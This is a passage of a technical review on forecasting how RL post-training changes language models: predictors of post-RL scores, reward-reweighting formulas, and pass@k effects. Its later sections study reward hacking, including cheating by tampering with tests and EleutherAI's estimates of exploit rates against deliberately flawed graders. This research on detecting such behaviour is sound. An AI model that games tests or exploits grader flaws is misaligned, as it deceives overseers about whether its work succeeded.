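Pass@64 could predict the result of RL because it can differ between models with the same pass@1. For example, if one model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem in half of its attempts, both have a pass@1 of 50%. But pass@64 is 50% for the first and almost 100% for the second. Since GRPO learns only from problems with mixed results, it could improve the second model but not the first.

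The table gives the Spearman correlation between each predictor and the score after RL.

| Models compared | SFT score | Held-back loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, different amounts and repetitions | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Mistral, different amounts and repetitions | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Llama, different selections of examples | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Mistral, different selections of examples | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

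The last two rows have no held-back loss because each selection contains a different kind of example, so the losses aren't comparable. A model trained on short solutions may have a high loss on long ones just because they are unfamiliar.

Predicting the models' final scores, rather than just their order, requires running RL on some of them. Kang and colleagues did this for half of the models, fitted a line between predictor and final score, and used it to predict the scores of the other half. For the Llama models with different amounts of SFT, R² was 0.57 with the SFT score as the predictor and 0.87 with pass@64. For the corresponding Mistral models, pass@64 predicted the order slightly better, but the held-back loss predicted the scores better, with an R² of 0.79 compared with 0.57. These two Mistral values varied by about 0.3 depending on how the models were split, so the difference between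 them is uncertain.

A developer who only wants to rank the candidates can skip these calibration runs, but still has to sample hundreds of attempts per problem. This takes little compute compared with RL runs of up to five days, although it takes a lot when answers are long. The tests covered only mathematics and GRPO.

### Pretraining loss in a controlled game

Pretraining loss was an excellent guide in chess, though a poor one for Zeng and colleagues' variants. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, the source of the log-linear law described earlier, researchers pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on records of human games. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move, followed by RL on puzzles, which gave a reward only if every move was correct.

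The researchers applied RL to only four model sizes, from 20 to 680 million parameters. They used 8 to 11 pretraining budgets per size, which gave 36 combinations. For each combination, they fitted the log-linear law and used it to estimate the score at a fixed amount of RL compute. Lower pretraining loss went with a higher score, with a Spearman correlation of −0.93 at 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations and −0.99 at 10²⁰. For any run that ended before 10²⁰ operations, the score at that point is extrapolated from the fitted line, so the −0.99 may partly reflect the fitted lines rather than measured scores.

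Pretraining also affected how quickly RL improved the models. The gain per tenfold increase in RL compute had a correlation of 0.84 with the logarithm of the number of pretraining tokens. Both findings go into one law:

R = f(L) + g(N, T) × log₁₀(C/Cref)

Here L is the pretraining loss, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and C the RL compute. The curve f gives the score at the reference compute Cref, and g gives the points added by each tenfold increase in C. When each run was left out in turn, the law fitted to the others predicted its result well, provided that the run's measured pretraining loss was supplied. On easy puzzles, the relation between pretraining and the speed of improvement did not hold for the stronger models, which had little left to gain.

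Pretraining loss tracked the score after RL more closely than it tracked the score after SFT. This is consistent with Kang and colleagues' finding that the score after SFT can be a misleading intermediate measure.

The chess results are cleaner than Zeng and colleagues' because the chess models were all trained to predict the next token in the same kind of games, so a lower loss nearly always meant a larger model or longer training. Zeng and colleagues held model size fixed and varied the pretraining task. Candidates are also easier to rank when their quality varies widely than when they are nearly equal.

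Using a game lets the researchers control all the data, check every move and complete dozens of full runs, so they can attribute a difference after RL to a particular change in pretraining. But their chess models have a vocabulary of 81 tokens, and all their pretraining data is relevant to the puzzles. A general model's pretraining data covers many subjects, so its average loss may fall because it has become better at predicting recipes or news reports. The study therefore supports measuring loss on text close to the target task, but its coefficients and its best division of compute may not apply to a general model.

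The researchers also tested a case closer to ordinary language models. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on text that was 70% mathematical, then applied SFT and RL to 14 checkpoints taken between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Checkpoints with lower loss again scored higher after RL, and those pretrained for longer improved faster. All 14 came from one pretraining run, so the result shows that loss can rank stages of one model's training, but not whether it can rank models from different developers.

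### Testing models on answers they did not write

Loss on general text is a poor basis for ranking models from different developers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 reasoning models from six families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on six difficult tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. The average Spearman correlation between loss on web pages and accuracy was only 0.36 in absolute value.

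Their alternative uses solutions written by three strong open models. The researchers run each candidate on these solutions without having it generate text, and record its probabilities for the next token at every position. From these they calculate, for example, how often the solution's actual token is among the candidate's five most probable, or how evenly the candidate spreads its probability over many tokens. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign high probability to the correct next step when given the earlier ones. Ten such statistics, each averaged with eight different weightings, such as one that emphasizes rare words, give 80 numbers per model and test.

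Patel and colleagues combined the 80 numbers in a linear formula fitted to rank models on four of the tests, then used it on the other two. Across all choices of the two tests, the correlation averaged 0.81. The best single statistic reached 0.54, and a combination of three reached 0.78.

The 0.81 measures how well the statistics rank models that have already gone through post-training. It doesn't show that the same statistics, computed on base models, would predict the outcome of a future run. The researchers also evaluated the formula on all 18 models after fitting it on about eleven of them, which made the test easier. A developer could have used those eleven models' ranking on the old tests to guess their ranking on the new ones, but the main comparison doesn't include this baseline.

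Patel and colleagues come closer to forecasting training, using checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model. They fitted a power law to a statistic over the early part of the model's post-training and extrapolated it to nearly twice the compute. The average error was 3.8% of the range over which the statistic moved. At the same checkpoints, the statistics had an average correlation of 0.84 with accuracy. This is promising, but converting a forecast of the statistic into a forecast of accuracy would add another error. When the researchers forecast accuracy directly, they used pretraining checkpoints and easier multiple-choice tests.

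*On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduces RuDE, which starts from base models. It covers tasks such as medical advice and creative writing, where a base model can't yet produce a proper answer. RuDE gives the base model two answers of similar length and tests whether it picks the better one. One answer meets every item on a list of criteria, and the other violates between one and five of them. A strong language model wrote the answers and another checked them, which produced 28,683 pairs in four subjects. People who reviewed 100 of the pairs agreed with the labels 92% of the time.

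Across base models from 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters, a model's accuracy at picking the better answer correlated above 0.9 with the score of its developer's own post-trained version. Standard knowledge tests such as MMLU correlated only weakly with results on medical questions. However, the range of models is very wide, and a company that is good at pretraining is probably good at post-training too, so the high correlation is little help in choosing between two similar candidates.

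The weakest models' scores are also hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-7B picked the better answer in 41% of cases, below the 50% expected from guessing. It may have had trouble with the format or length of the prompts, a problem that would matter less after training.

Li and colleagues tested their ranking by training three models with RL for 200 steps on medical questions, using the same rewards for each. Qwen2.5-14B finished first, Qwen3-4B second and Qwen2.5-7B last, matching the order of their RuDE scores. Ranking them by size would have wrongly put Qwen3-4B last. But a random ranking of three models is right one time in six, so this is only weak evidence that the method predicts the results of RL.

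### Small trial runs

A developer can also run the intended training on smaller models and extrapolate to a large one. Tan and colleagues, whose formula for the share of failures appeared earlier, did this for RL on mathematics. In that formula, log L = −k × log C + E, the constant k determines how quickly compute reduces failures. They found that it depends on the number of parameters N in this way:

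k(N) = Kmax / (1 + N0/N)

Kmax is the highest possible value of k, and N0 is the model size at which k reaches half of it. If N0 were 8 billion parameters, k would be 80% of Kmax at 32 billion and 90% at 72 billion.

Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to six Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and predicted k for the 72-billion-parameter model. The prediction closely matched the real run. A developer could use this kind of forecast across sizes, but it extends only from 32 to 72 billion parameters, a factor of 2.25. Since k was already leveling off, assuming the 32-billion model's value might have worked almost as well. The formula also leaves out E, so predicting a score requires some measurement of the large model. The same pattern fits Llama 3 models from 1 to 70 billion parameters, but that fit included the largest model.

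Trial runs can use fewer problems by repeating them. Tan and colleagues held the total amount of RL training fixed and found that repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times did not significantly reduce performance, although 100 repetitions led to overfitting.

Small models are much less useful when they can hardly do the task. Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, followed models of several sizes through pretraining on the same data. The larger models improved steadily on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, while the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model fluctuated and tended to fall. A developer who relied on the small model would have concluded that more of this data makes a model worse at mathematics.

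Chance can hide progress when a model solves very few of the test problems. A model that solves 2% of 500 problems solves 10, and that number will typically vary by about three from one test to the next. An improvement to 2.5% would add only two or three problems, too few to distinguish from chance.

Koh and colleagues get a steadier signal from the small model by measuring its loss on solutions written by a much stronger model. Their method, rBridge, gives more weight to tokens the stronger model was confident about. They used the 1-billion-parameter model's rBridge loss to predict the accuracy of models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, and of the 13-billion model after SFT. The average errors were 1.3 to 1.5 percentage points, smaller than with any of six alternatives. Errors would probably be larger in a real forecast, because the researchers compared small and large models at the same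 points in pretraining, when losses are falling and accuracies rising together. Most of the held-out checkpoints also lay between checkpoints used for the fit.

Ranking datasets is a harder test because it removes this shared trend. Koh and colleagues used models with 4 to 98 million parameters to predict how 25 pretraining datasets would rank for a 1.2-billion-parameter model on two question-answering tests. With rBridge, they ordered 81% of the dataset pairs correctly, while ranking by the smallest models' ordinary accuracy was no better than guessing. Patel and colleagues later passed 85% on a similar comparison, using trial models that took about a hundred-thousandth of the large model's compute, but they picked the best of their 80 statistics after seeing the results. Both studies predicted performance before any post-training.

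A predictor that works for one choice may fail for another. When Patel and colleagues applied rBridge to their 18 reasoning models, its correlation with accuracy was only 0.33, slightly lower than that of loss on web pages.

Even with a steadier measurement, a small RL trial is informative only if the model can already solve some of the problems. It gets no useful reward from problems it never solves, so developers can't use a run on those problems to predict how a larger model would learn. The chess models with 20 million parameters were informative because they could already solve some of the puzzles. A developer can check this by sampling from the small model before the trial, and can switch to easier problems or a larger model if it never succeeds.

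## Reweighting sampled outputs by their rewards

For one idealized kind of RL, an exact formula lets us forecast the trained model's behavior without any training, using outputs sampled from the starting model and their rewards. The formula works for any behavior that a person or program can recognize in an output.

### The ideal result of KL-penalized RL

RL with a KL penalty looks for the distribution p over outputs that maximizes

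average reward under p − β × KL(p, p0)

Here p0 is the starting model and β is the strength of the penalty. The solution, which is also the basis for imitating other penalties by mixing logits, is

p*(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward of output y, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of the formula and solve for the reward, which gives r(y) = β × log(p*(y)/p0(y)) + β × log Z. Substituting this into the first expression turns it into

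β × log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

Only the last term depends on p. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum is at p = p*.

The forecaster samples outputs from the starting model and weights each by exp(r/β). The predicted frequency of a behavior after training is the total weight of the outputs that show it, divided by the total weight of all outputs.

In an invented example, a model writes 1,000 programs for one task. Of the 200 that use recursion, 120 are correct, as are 240 of the other 800. A correct program earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.5, each correct program has a weight of e², or 7.4, and each wrong one a weight of 1. Reweighting raises the share of programs that use recursion from 20% to 29%. As β approaches zero, only correct programs count, and the share approaches 120/360, or 33%.

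### The covariance rule

It is convenient to write t for 1/β. The starting model corresponds to t = 0, and t grows as the penalty gets weaker. Let b be 1 for outputs that show the behavior and 0 for the rest, and let F be the behavior's frequency. Differentiating the forecast with respect to t gives

dF/dt = average of (b × r) − (average of b) × (average of r)

This is the covariance of the behavior and the reward over the model's outputs at t. It equals F × (1 − F) × D, where D is the average reward of outputs with the behavior minus the average reward of outputs without it.

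In the example, recursive programs have an average reward of 0.6 and the others 0.3, so the frequency of recursion initially rises by 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3, or 4.8 percentage points per unit of t. At that rate, it would reach 29.6% at t = 2, close to the exact 29.3%.

Under this rule, a behavior can spread without causing the reward. For example, recursion becomes more common if it merely tends to appear in correct programs. Because of the factor F × (1 − F), a very rare behavior gains few percentage points at first, even if its reward is much higher than average.

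### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling is a simpler stand-in for RL. It draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest reward. The forecaster then measures how often the kept outputs show the behavior. A larger n corresponds to more RL.

The KL divergence between the kept outputs and the starting model has a simple upper bound:

KL ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

To derive the KL divergence, suppose that all rewards differ and that no single output is very likely. Let u be the share of the starting model's outputs with a lower reward than a given output. That output is selected if the other n − 1 draws all have lower rewards, so selection multiplies its probability by n × u^(n − 1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected outputs. Log u averages −1/n over these outputs, so the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. If several outputs tie, selection changes the distribution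 less, and the divergence is lower.

The bound on the KL divergence is 0.64 for n = 4, 1.84 for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Best-of-n can therefore approximate only runs that stay fairly close to the starting model. Reaching a KL divergence of 20 would take about 1.3 billion samples per prompt.

One batch of N samples is enough to estimate the best-of-n result for every n up to N. When the outputs are sorted from lowest to highest reward, the output in position i is the best of n randomly chosen ones with probability C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n). Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards, so unlike the exponential formula, it gives the same forecast if the developer multiplies every reward by ten. The drawback is that it ignores how much higher one output's reward is than another's.

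### When a few samples decide the forecast

As t grows, the highest-reward samples take up most of the total weight. The usual measure of the problem is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

The effective sample size equals the number of samples when all weights are the same and approaches 1 when one sample has nearly all the weight. With rewards of 0 and 1, it falls at worst to about the number of successes. If 10 of 1,000 samples succeed, a forecast for large t depends on those 10 outputs.

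The loss is more severe when rewards can take many values. If they follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the effective share of the samples is exp(−t²σ²). That is 37% when tσ = 1, 1.8% when tσ = 2, and 0.01% when tσ = 3, which leaves an effective sample size of about one from 10,000 samples.

In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) measured the effective sample size in a method that generates 64 outputs in parallel and weights them by their probability under the model. It fell from 64 to about 8 within 64 tokens. The method then copies the outputs with high weights and drops others. By the end, the 64 outputs had only six distinct beginnings.

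The effective sample size doesn't account for outputs that are missing from the sample. Suppose that one output has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a reward of 1, while all others have a reward of 0. At t = 14, the formula gives this output 92% of the probability, but a sample of 1,000 outputs has a 99% chance of missing it. All the sampled weights would then be equal, the effective sample size would be 1,000, its maximum, and the forecast would be zero. Importance sampling can help the forecaster find rare exploits, but only with a way to make them more common in the sample.

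### A cheat that always works

Suppose a coding model cheats in 0.1% of its attempts, for example by tampering with the tests. Cheating always earns a reward of 1. Honest attempts earn 1 with probability s and 0 otherwise.

Reweighting the outputs to one prompt gives the cheat a frequency of

0.001 × e^t / (0.001 × e^t + 0.999 × (s × e^t + 1 − s))

As t grows, this approaches 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × s). If honest attempts succeed half the time, the cheat's share of outputs never exceeds 0.2%. If they succeed 1% of the time, its share levels off at about 9%. Once failures have disappeared, every remaining output has a reward of 1, so the covariance is zero and reweighting doesn't favor cheating over honest success. Best-of-n has the same limits if it chooses at random among tied outputs.

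But a model may not be able to learn separately which honest attempts succeed on each prompt. Suppose instead that it learns one general preference between cheating and trying honestly, and that its honest success rate stays the same. The average reward is then 1 for cheating and s for trying honestly. Applying the exponential formula to these two strategies multiplies the odds of cheating by exp(t × (1 − s)). The table gives the frequency of cheating under each assumption.

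| t | Single outputs, s = 50% | Single outputs, s = 1% | Shared strategy, s = 50% | Shared strategy, s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 3 | 0.19% | 1.7% | 0.45% | 1.9% |
| 7 | 0.20% | 8.4% | 3.2% | 51% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 9.1% | 13% | 95% |
| 14 | 0.20% | 9.1% | 52% | 99.9% |

With a shared strategy, cheating passes 50% when t reaches about 13.8 if honest attempts succeed half the time, and about 7.0 if they succeed 1% of the time. The samples and rewards are identical under both assumptions, so the forecaster cannot use them to determine whether cheating will stay at 0.2% or take over.

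The outcome also depends on whether the model gets better at honest work. Cheng and colleagues developed a theory of RL in which the model learns both which strategy to choose and how to execute it. By their formulas, if the honest strategy starts at s = 1%, cheating would reach about 1.4% at most, then fall back toward 0.1% as the penalty weakens further. With a weak enough penalty, the model learns to succeed almost every time with the honest strategy, and cheating loses its advantage. This requires the training problems to be learnable, and the hardest ones may not be.

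The variable t also doesn't count training steps. In the same theory, ordinary gradient training changes a strategy's logit at a rate proportional to the strategy's probability. If cheating has a frequency of 0.1%, its odds would initially grow about 500 times more slowly than exp(t × (1 − s)) would with t as training time. The formula gives the endpoint of training for a given penalty, so a forecaster still has to work out how far a particular run will get.

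### How learning spreads between prompts

Reweighting samples differs from training mainly because the exponential formula treats every prompt separately. A real model uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update made on one prompt also changes the outputs for others.

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, calculates how much a small update in one context affects the model's outputs in others. At each position, the model converts the text so far into a feature vector, from which its last layer calculates the logits. Training the last layer to make a token more probable in one context also raises that token's logit in any other context with a similar feature vector. The cosine similarity between the vectors of different samples averaged 0.61 in one 3-billion-parameter model and 0.66 in another, so updates to the last layer tend to raise a rewarded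 token's logit in almost every context. Updates to the earlier layers can distinguish between contexts better, so similar feature vectors don't imply that the full update affects all contexts equally.

Cheng and colleagues prove a more specific result about strategies. They assume that the model first chooses a strategy z from a fixed list and then carries it out. For a new prompt x′ and training prompts x1, x2 and so on,

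p_t(z | x′) ∝ p_0(z | x′) × product over i of [p_t(z | xi) / p_0(z | xi)]^c(x′, xi)

Here p_0 and p_t are the probabilities before training and at time t. The overlap c is the dot product of the two prompts' feature vectors divided by the squared length of the training prompt's vector. Training on xi has no effect on x′ when c = 0, and changes the odds between strategies by the same factor on both prompts when c = 1.

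Small overlaps can add up. If training doubles the odds of cheating on each of ten prompts, and a new prompt has an overlap of 0.3 with each, the odds of cheating on the new prompt rise by a factor of 2^(10 × 0.3), or 8.

The theorem also describes which strategies remain when the KL penalty becomes very weak. Each strategy has a total, which is the sum of the new prompt's overlaps with all the training prompts that the strategy can solve. The model keeps only the strategies with the highest total, in their original proportions. If a model uses strategies A, B and C in 60%, 30% and 10% of its attempts at a new problem, and A and B tie for the highest total, then after training it uses A two thirds of the time and B one third. If only C solves the problem, the model can no longer solve it, even though no training example penalized C on that problem.

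The proof assumes that the feature vectors never change and that the training prompts don't overlap with each other. Cheng and colleagues also don't try to predict a run from overlaps measured in a real model. The theorem explains why a forecast from separate prompts can fail, but it doesn't yet provide a better one.

The variety of training tasks also affects which behaviors become common. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, reasoning about how to obtain reward competes with behaviors that earn reward without such reasoning. Reward-seeking reasoning can start out rarer and still dominate after training on sufficiently diverse tasks. One explanation is that every task reinforces a strategy that works everywhere, while only one task reinforces a strategy specific to it. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring which training pressures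 make a trait more common, and tests it on several RL pipelines.

### Which problems RL gains and loses

If RL only reweighted the outputs to each prompt by their correctness, it would multiply the odds of a correct answer by e^t, so pass@k would rise for every k and no problem would become harder to solve. In practice, RL often lowers pass@k when k is large. According to Cheng and colleagues, Yue and colleagues reported in 2025 that RL improved results with few attempts but reduced the share of problems solved with many. Researchers have cited this as evidence that RL mostly increases the frequency of solutions the model could already find and adds few new ones.

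Cheng and colleagues' own results are mixed. They sampled 1,024 answers to each problem from Qwen3-14B before and after RL on mathematics. The table gives the results in percent. BoxNet is a planning puzzle in which the model moves colored boxes to their targets.

| Test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@1024 before | pass@1024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 87.1 | 97.8 | 96.6 |
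| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 33.5 | 90.0 | 83.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 24.0 | 76.7 | 83.3 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 | 51.0 |

For the AIME 2024 row, applying the formula to each test problem would greatly overestimate the score. The starting model solved 27 of the 30 problems at least once, so with a weak penalty the forecast would approach 90%. The trained model actually scored 33.5%, because it never trained on these problems and only part of what it learned elsewhere carried over.

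The changes in pass@1024 on AIME are small. On the 2024 test, the trained model never solved two problems that the original had solved, one three times and the other once. On the 2025 test, it solved two that the original had never solved, one 24 times and the other once. Two problems out of 30 are too few to show a real difference in either direction.

A few problems can decide the result because pass@N depends mainly on problems that the model solves about once in N attempts. Losing a working strategy on those problems therefore matters more than a large gain elsewhere. For example, if RL removes every working strategy from at least 20% of the problems, and the original model solved 95% of the problems at a rate above 0.29% of attempts each, Cheng and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the original model's pass@1024 is more than 10 points higher than the trained model's. If RL instead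 makes very rare strategies common enough to appear within N attempts, the trained model has the higher pass@N. Either outcome is possible without RL adding any new strategy.

The gains on BoxNet are larger and harder to attribute to chance. Training on mathematics lowered the pass@1 of another model, Gemma-3-12B, from 9.1% to 7.3%, but raised its pass@1024 from 16% to 30%. It solved one puzzle in none of 1,024 attempts before RL and in 749 (73%) afterward, so a forecast from the earlier samples would have been zero. Zero successes in 1,024 attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to about 0.29%, so the original model may have been able to solve the puzzle very occasionally.

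Cheng and colleagues also compared strategies by sampling 16 answers from Qwen before RL and 16 after for each of 240 questions, then using a language model to group the answers by their main idea. The average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. On one coding problem, all 16 original answers compared every pair of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 later answers used binary search.

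The original model may already have used these strategies, since a strategy it uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of being absent from 16 samples. Comparing the first batch with a second batch of 16 answers from the original model would show how much of the 12.7% is due to chance, because the second batch would also contain some strategies missing from the first. Either way, the first 16 samples gave a forecaster no information about strategies that later produced one answer in eight.

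### Does RL only reweight existing outputs?

Several replies to Yue and colleagues dispute that the loss at large k is inherent in RL. Cheng and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Liu, Diao and colleagues, *ProRL*, which reports that models solved a wider range of problems after prolonged training. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found that the comparison can change if graders check the reasoning as well as the final answer. A model can get an answer right by luck if it has many attempts. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, Qwen reached a pass@1024 of 100% before RL, as random guessing would.

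Changing the reward can prevent the loss too. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) added a bonus for variety to the reward. The method averaged the model's internal feature vectors for each output and gave a larger bonus to outputs whose average differed from those of other answers to the same prompt. The bonus eliminated the drop in pass@k at large k that standard GRPO had caused. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B trained with the bonus solved as many problems in 80 attempts as the GRPO version did in 256.

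The bonus also complicates reweighting because it makes an output's reward depend on the other outputs in its group. A forecaster therefore can't calculate the reward once and reuse it as the model changes. GRPO's group-based advantages already cause a milder form of this problem.

A more direct way to test whether RL only reweights the starting model's outputs is to sharpen that model's distribution without training and compare the result with RL. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) aimed to sample from the starting model's distribution raised to a power, p0(y)^α, and rescaled, which makes probable outputs more probable. As Talwar and colleagues point out, this sharpened distribution is the ideal result of KL-penalized RL when the reward is β × (α − 1) × log p0(y), which is higher for outputs that are already likely under the starting model, whether or not they are correct.

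Sampling exactly from this distribution would require the probability of every possible output. Karan and Du approximate it by writing the answer in blocks of 192 tokens. After each block, the method picks a random earlier position, rewrites everything after it and decides at random whether to keep the new version, favoring more probable text. It repeats this ten times per block and so generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

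The table compares the results at α = 4 with those of GRPO, in percent. Low-temperature sampling takes less compute and sharpens each token's probabilities separately. HumanEval is a coding test, and the GRPO model was trained only on mathematics.

| Model and test | Original | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
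| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

Power sampling predicted about 86% of the gain in mathematics scores that GRPO gave the two Qwen models. Sampling at low temperature alone predicted 67% of the gain for one model and 54% for the other. For Phi, the power sampling forecasts were 10 points too high on mathematics and 60 points too high on coding, where GRPO made the model worse.

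Even where the scores were close, GRPO's outputs were concentrated among those to which the original model assigned the highest probability, while power sampling's were more varied. Power sampling also had a higher pass@k than GRPO on MATH500 for every k above 1. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) makes the method more than ten times faster and argues that the reasoning abilities RL brings out are already largely present in the starting model.

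Talwar and colleagues question whether the match is evidence about the power distribution. They found that existing methods do not reach that distribution with realistic amounts of computation. A version of best-of-n that periodically keeps the most probable partial answers largely reproduced the gains. When they trained a model to match the power distribution much more closely, accuracy improved over low-temperature sampling only for some models and tasks. The similar scores in Karan and Du's experiments are therefore weak evidence that RL produces a sharpened copy of the starting model.

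A test on harder problems went against that view. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. A version of power sampling that rewrites only at selected positions scored 9.8%. On the easier MATH-500, standard power sampling raised the score from 71.1% to 73.5%, while RL raised it to 84.4%, so power sampling captured 18% of RL's gain. Part of the difference from Karan and Du's results comes from the baseline, because Zhang and colleagues sampled the original model at a low temperature. Against a low-temperature baseline, Karan and Du's method still captured 61% and 70% of RL's gain for their two Qwen models, so the model or RL recipe probably matters too.

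To find which tokens produced the gain, Zhang and colleagues then let the original model write each answer but substituted the RL model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed. This changed about 4% of the tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain. Merely forcing the original model to open with "Alright", as the RL model usually did, raised its score to 13.2%, which recovered 35% of the gain. Using the original model's own most probable token at the later points of disagreement raised the score only to 14.7%, compared with 18.4% for the RL model's tokens.

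Finding these tokens requires the trained model, so the method can't forecast a run that hasn't happened. But the result shows why a small forecasting error can matter. Each borrowed token changes everything the original model writes afterward, and the borrowed 4% nearly doubled the average length of its answers. The common opening also resembles the shared strategy in the cheating example, because training made the model begin its answers to very different problems in much the same way.

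### Changing the starting probability

Clay and colleagues tested the role of the starting model by changing it before RL. They trained each model on the film quotation to make it more common, and trained separate copies to give it such a low probability that they almost never produced it. They then ran RL with a reward for the exact quotation. The table shows how often the two smaller models produced it.

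| Model | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, quotation made common | 14.0% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen2-1.5B, quotation made common | 8.0% | 92.5% |

All the copies trained to avoid the quotation stayed at zero, as reweighting would predict.

The other results fit the exponential formula less well. Under the formula, the same reward and penalty multiply the odds of the quotation by the same factor whatever its starting probability. In Qwen3-1.7B, RL multiplied the odds by 23 when the quotation was rare and by about 460 when it was common. In Qwen2-1.5B, the factors were 2.3 and about 140. A forecaster who measured the factor on the common version and applied it to the rare one would have predicted about 31% for Qwen2-1.5B, when the actual result was 0.71%. This overestimate is consistent with Cheng and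 colleagues' equations, in which rare strategies gain more slowly, and with how seldom a model samples a rare output during a short run.

A reward that gives partial credit can instead make the formula predict too little improvement. When Clay and colleagues rewarded Qwen3-1.7B for text that resembled the quotation, its rate of exact matches rose to nearly 50%, compared with 10% under the all-or-nothing reward. Training first made rough approximations more common, and the model then produced closer ones from which it could learn. Reweighting a fixed set of samples can show that the approximations will become more common, but it can't add the closer ones that the model would write later. A forecaster could find those by sampling again from an early checkpoint, but that requires starting the run.

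The covariance rule also fails when rewards are random. Random rewards have no covariance with any behavior, so the rule predicts no change. But Clay and colleagues trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 mathematics prompts, and its score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 86% to about 32% within 400 steps. The same kind of training improved the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Their explanation is that a model samples its most likely answers most often, so random rewards reinforce those answers more than others. Whether this helps or harms the model depends on how often those answers were already correct.

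## Forecasting reward hacking and other unwanted behaviour

The film quotation was a convenient behavior to forecast because Clay and colleagues had chosen it in advance, a program could detect it, and most of the models already produced it occasionally. A developer worried about reward hacking may have none of these advantages.

Measuring rare behavior takes many more samples than measuring an ordinary score, which needs only about a thousand problems. If a model cheats once in 10,000 attempts, a forecaster needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it cheat at least once. Detecting a change in the rate takes even more. If the rate doubled between two checkpoints, a forecaster who sampled 120,000 attempts from each would expect to see 12 cases and then 24. The standard error of the difference would be about 6, so the doubling would be barely detectable.

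The forecaster also has to know what to count. A detector built for known tricks may miss the one that RL reinforces.

### Estimating the rate of a rare exploit

In a 2026 experiment, EleutherAI tried to estimate how often a model would cheat while cheating was still too rare to sample. The researchers used about 1,200 coding problems, each graded by a program with a deliberate flaw. One grader skipped every test if the code contained a certain phrase. Another left the expected answers where the submitted code could read them. A solution counted as an exploit if it passed the flawed grader but failed a secure one. Each problem came with a hint containing enough information to exploit the flaw.

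The researchers fine-tuned GPT-OSS-20b, the model under study, on examples of exploits, saving checkpoints along the way. To find out how it might reason its way to an exploit, they used a method they call reasoning interpolation. They fine-tuned a second copy of the model, the donor, to write exploits directly after the question, with no reasoning. When they then let the donor reason before answering, it still produced exploits in about 34% of cases, and its reasoning usually revealed the intention to exploit. Because the fine-tuning examples contained no reasoning, the donor's reasoning still resembled the original model's. The researchers gave the first few words of this reasoning to the model under study, which then finished the answer.

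With such an opening, the model cheats much more often than it would by itself. Importance sampling corrects for this. Each exploit counts with the weight

probability of the opening under the model / probability of the opening under the donor

and the estimated rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of attempts.

In an invented example, the donor writes one opening 10% of the time and the model writes it once in 100,000 answers, so the weight is 0.0001. If 40% of the answers that start this way are exploits, this opening adds 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.0001, or 4 in a million, to the estimate. Ordinary sampling would need 250,000 answers on average to find one such exploit. But the model might also write a harmless opening 1% of the time, with exploits in 1% of the answers that start with it. If the donor never writes that opening, the estimate misses these exploits, which add 100 in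 a million to the true rate.

EleutherAI compared the estimates with rates measured by ordinary sampling, using up to 64 attempts per problem.

| Checkpoint | Estimated exploit rate | Measured exploit rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.0 × 10⁻³ |
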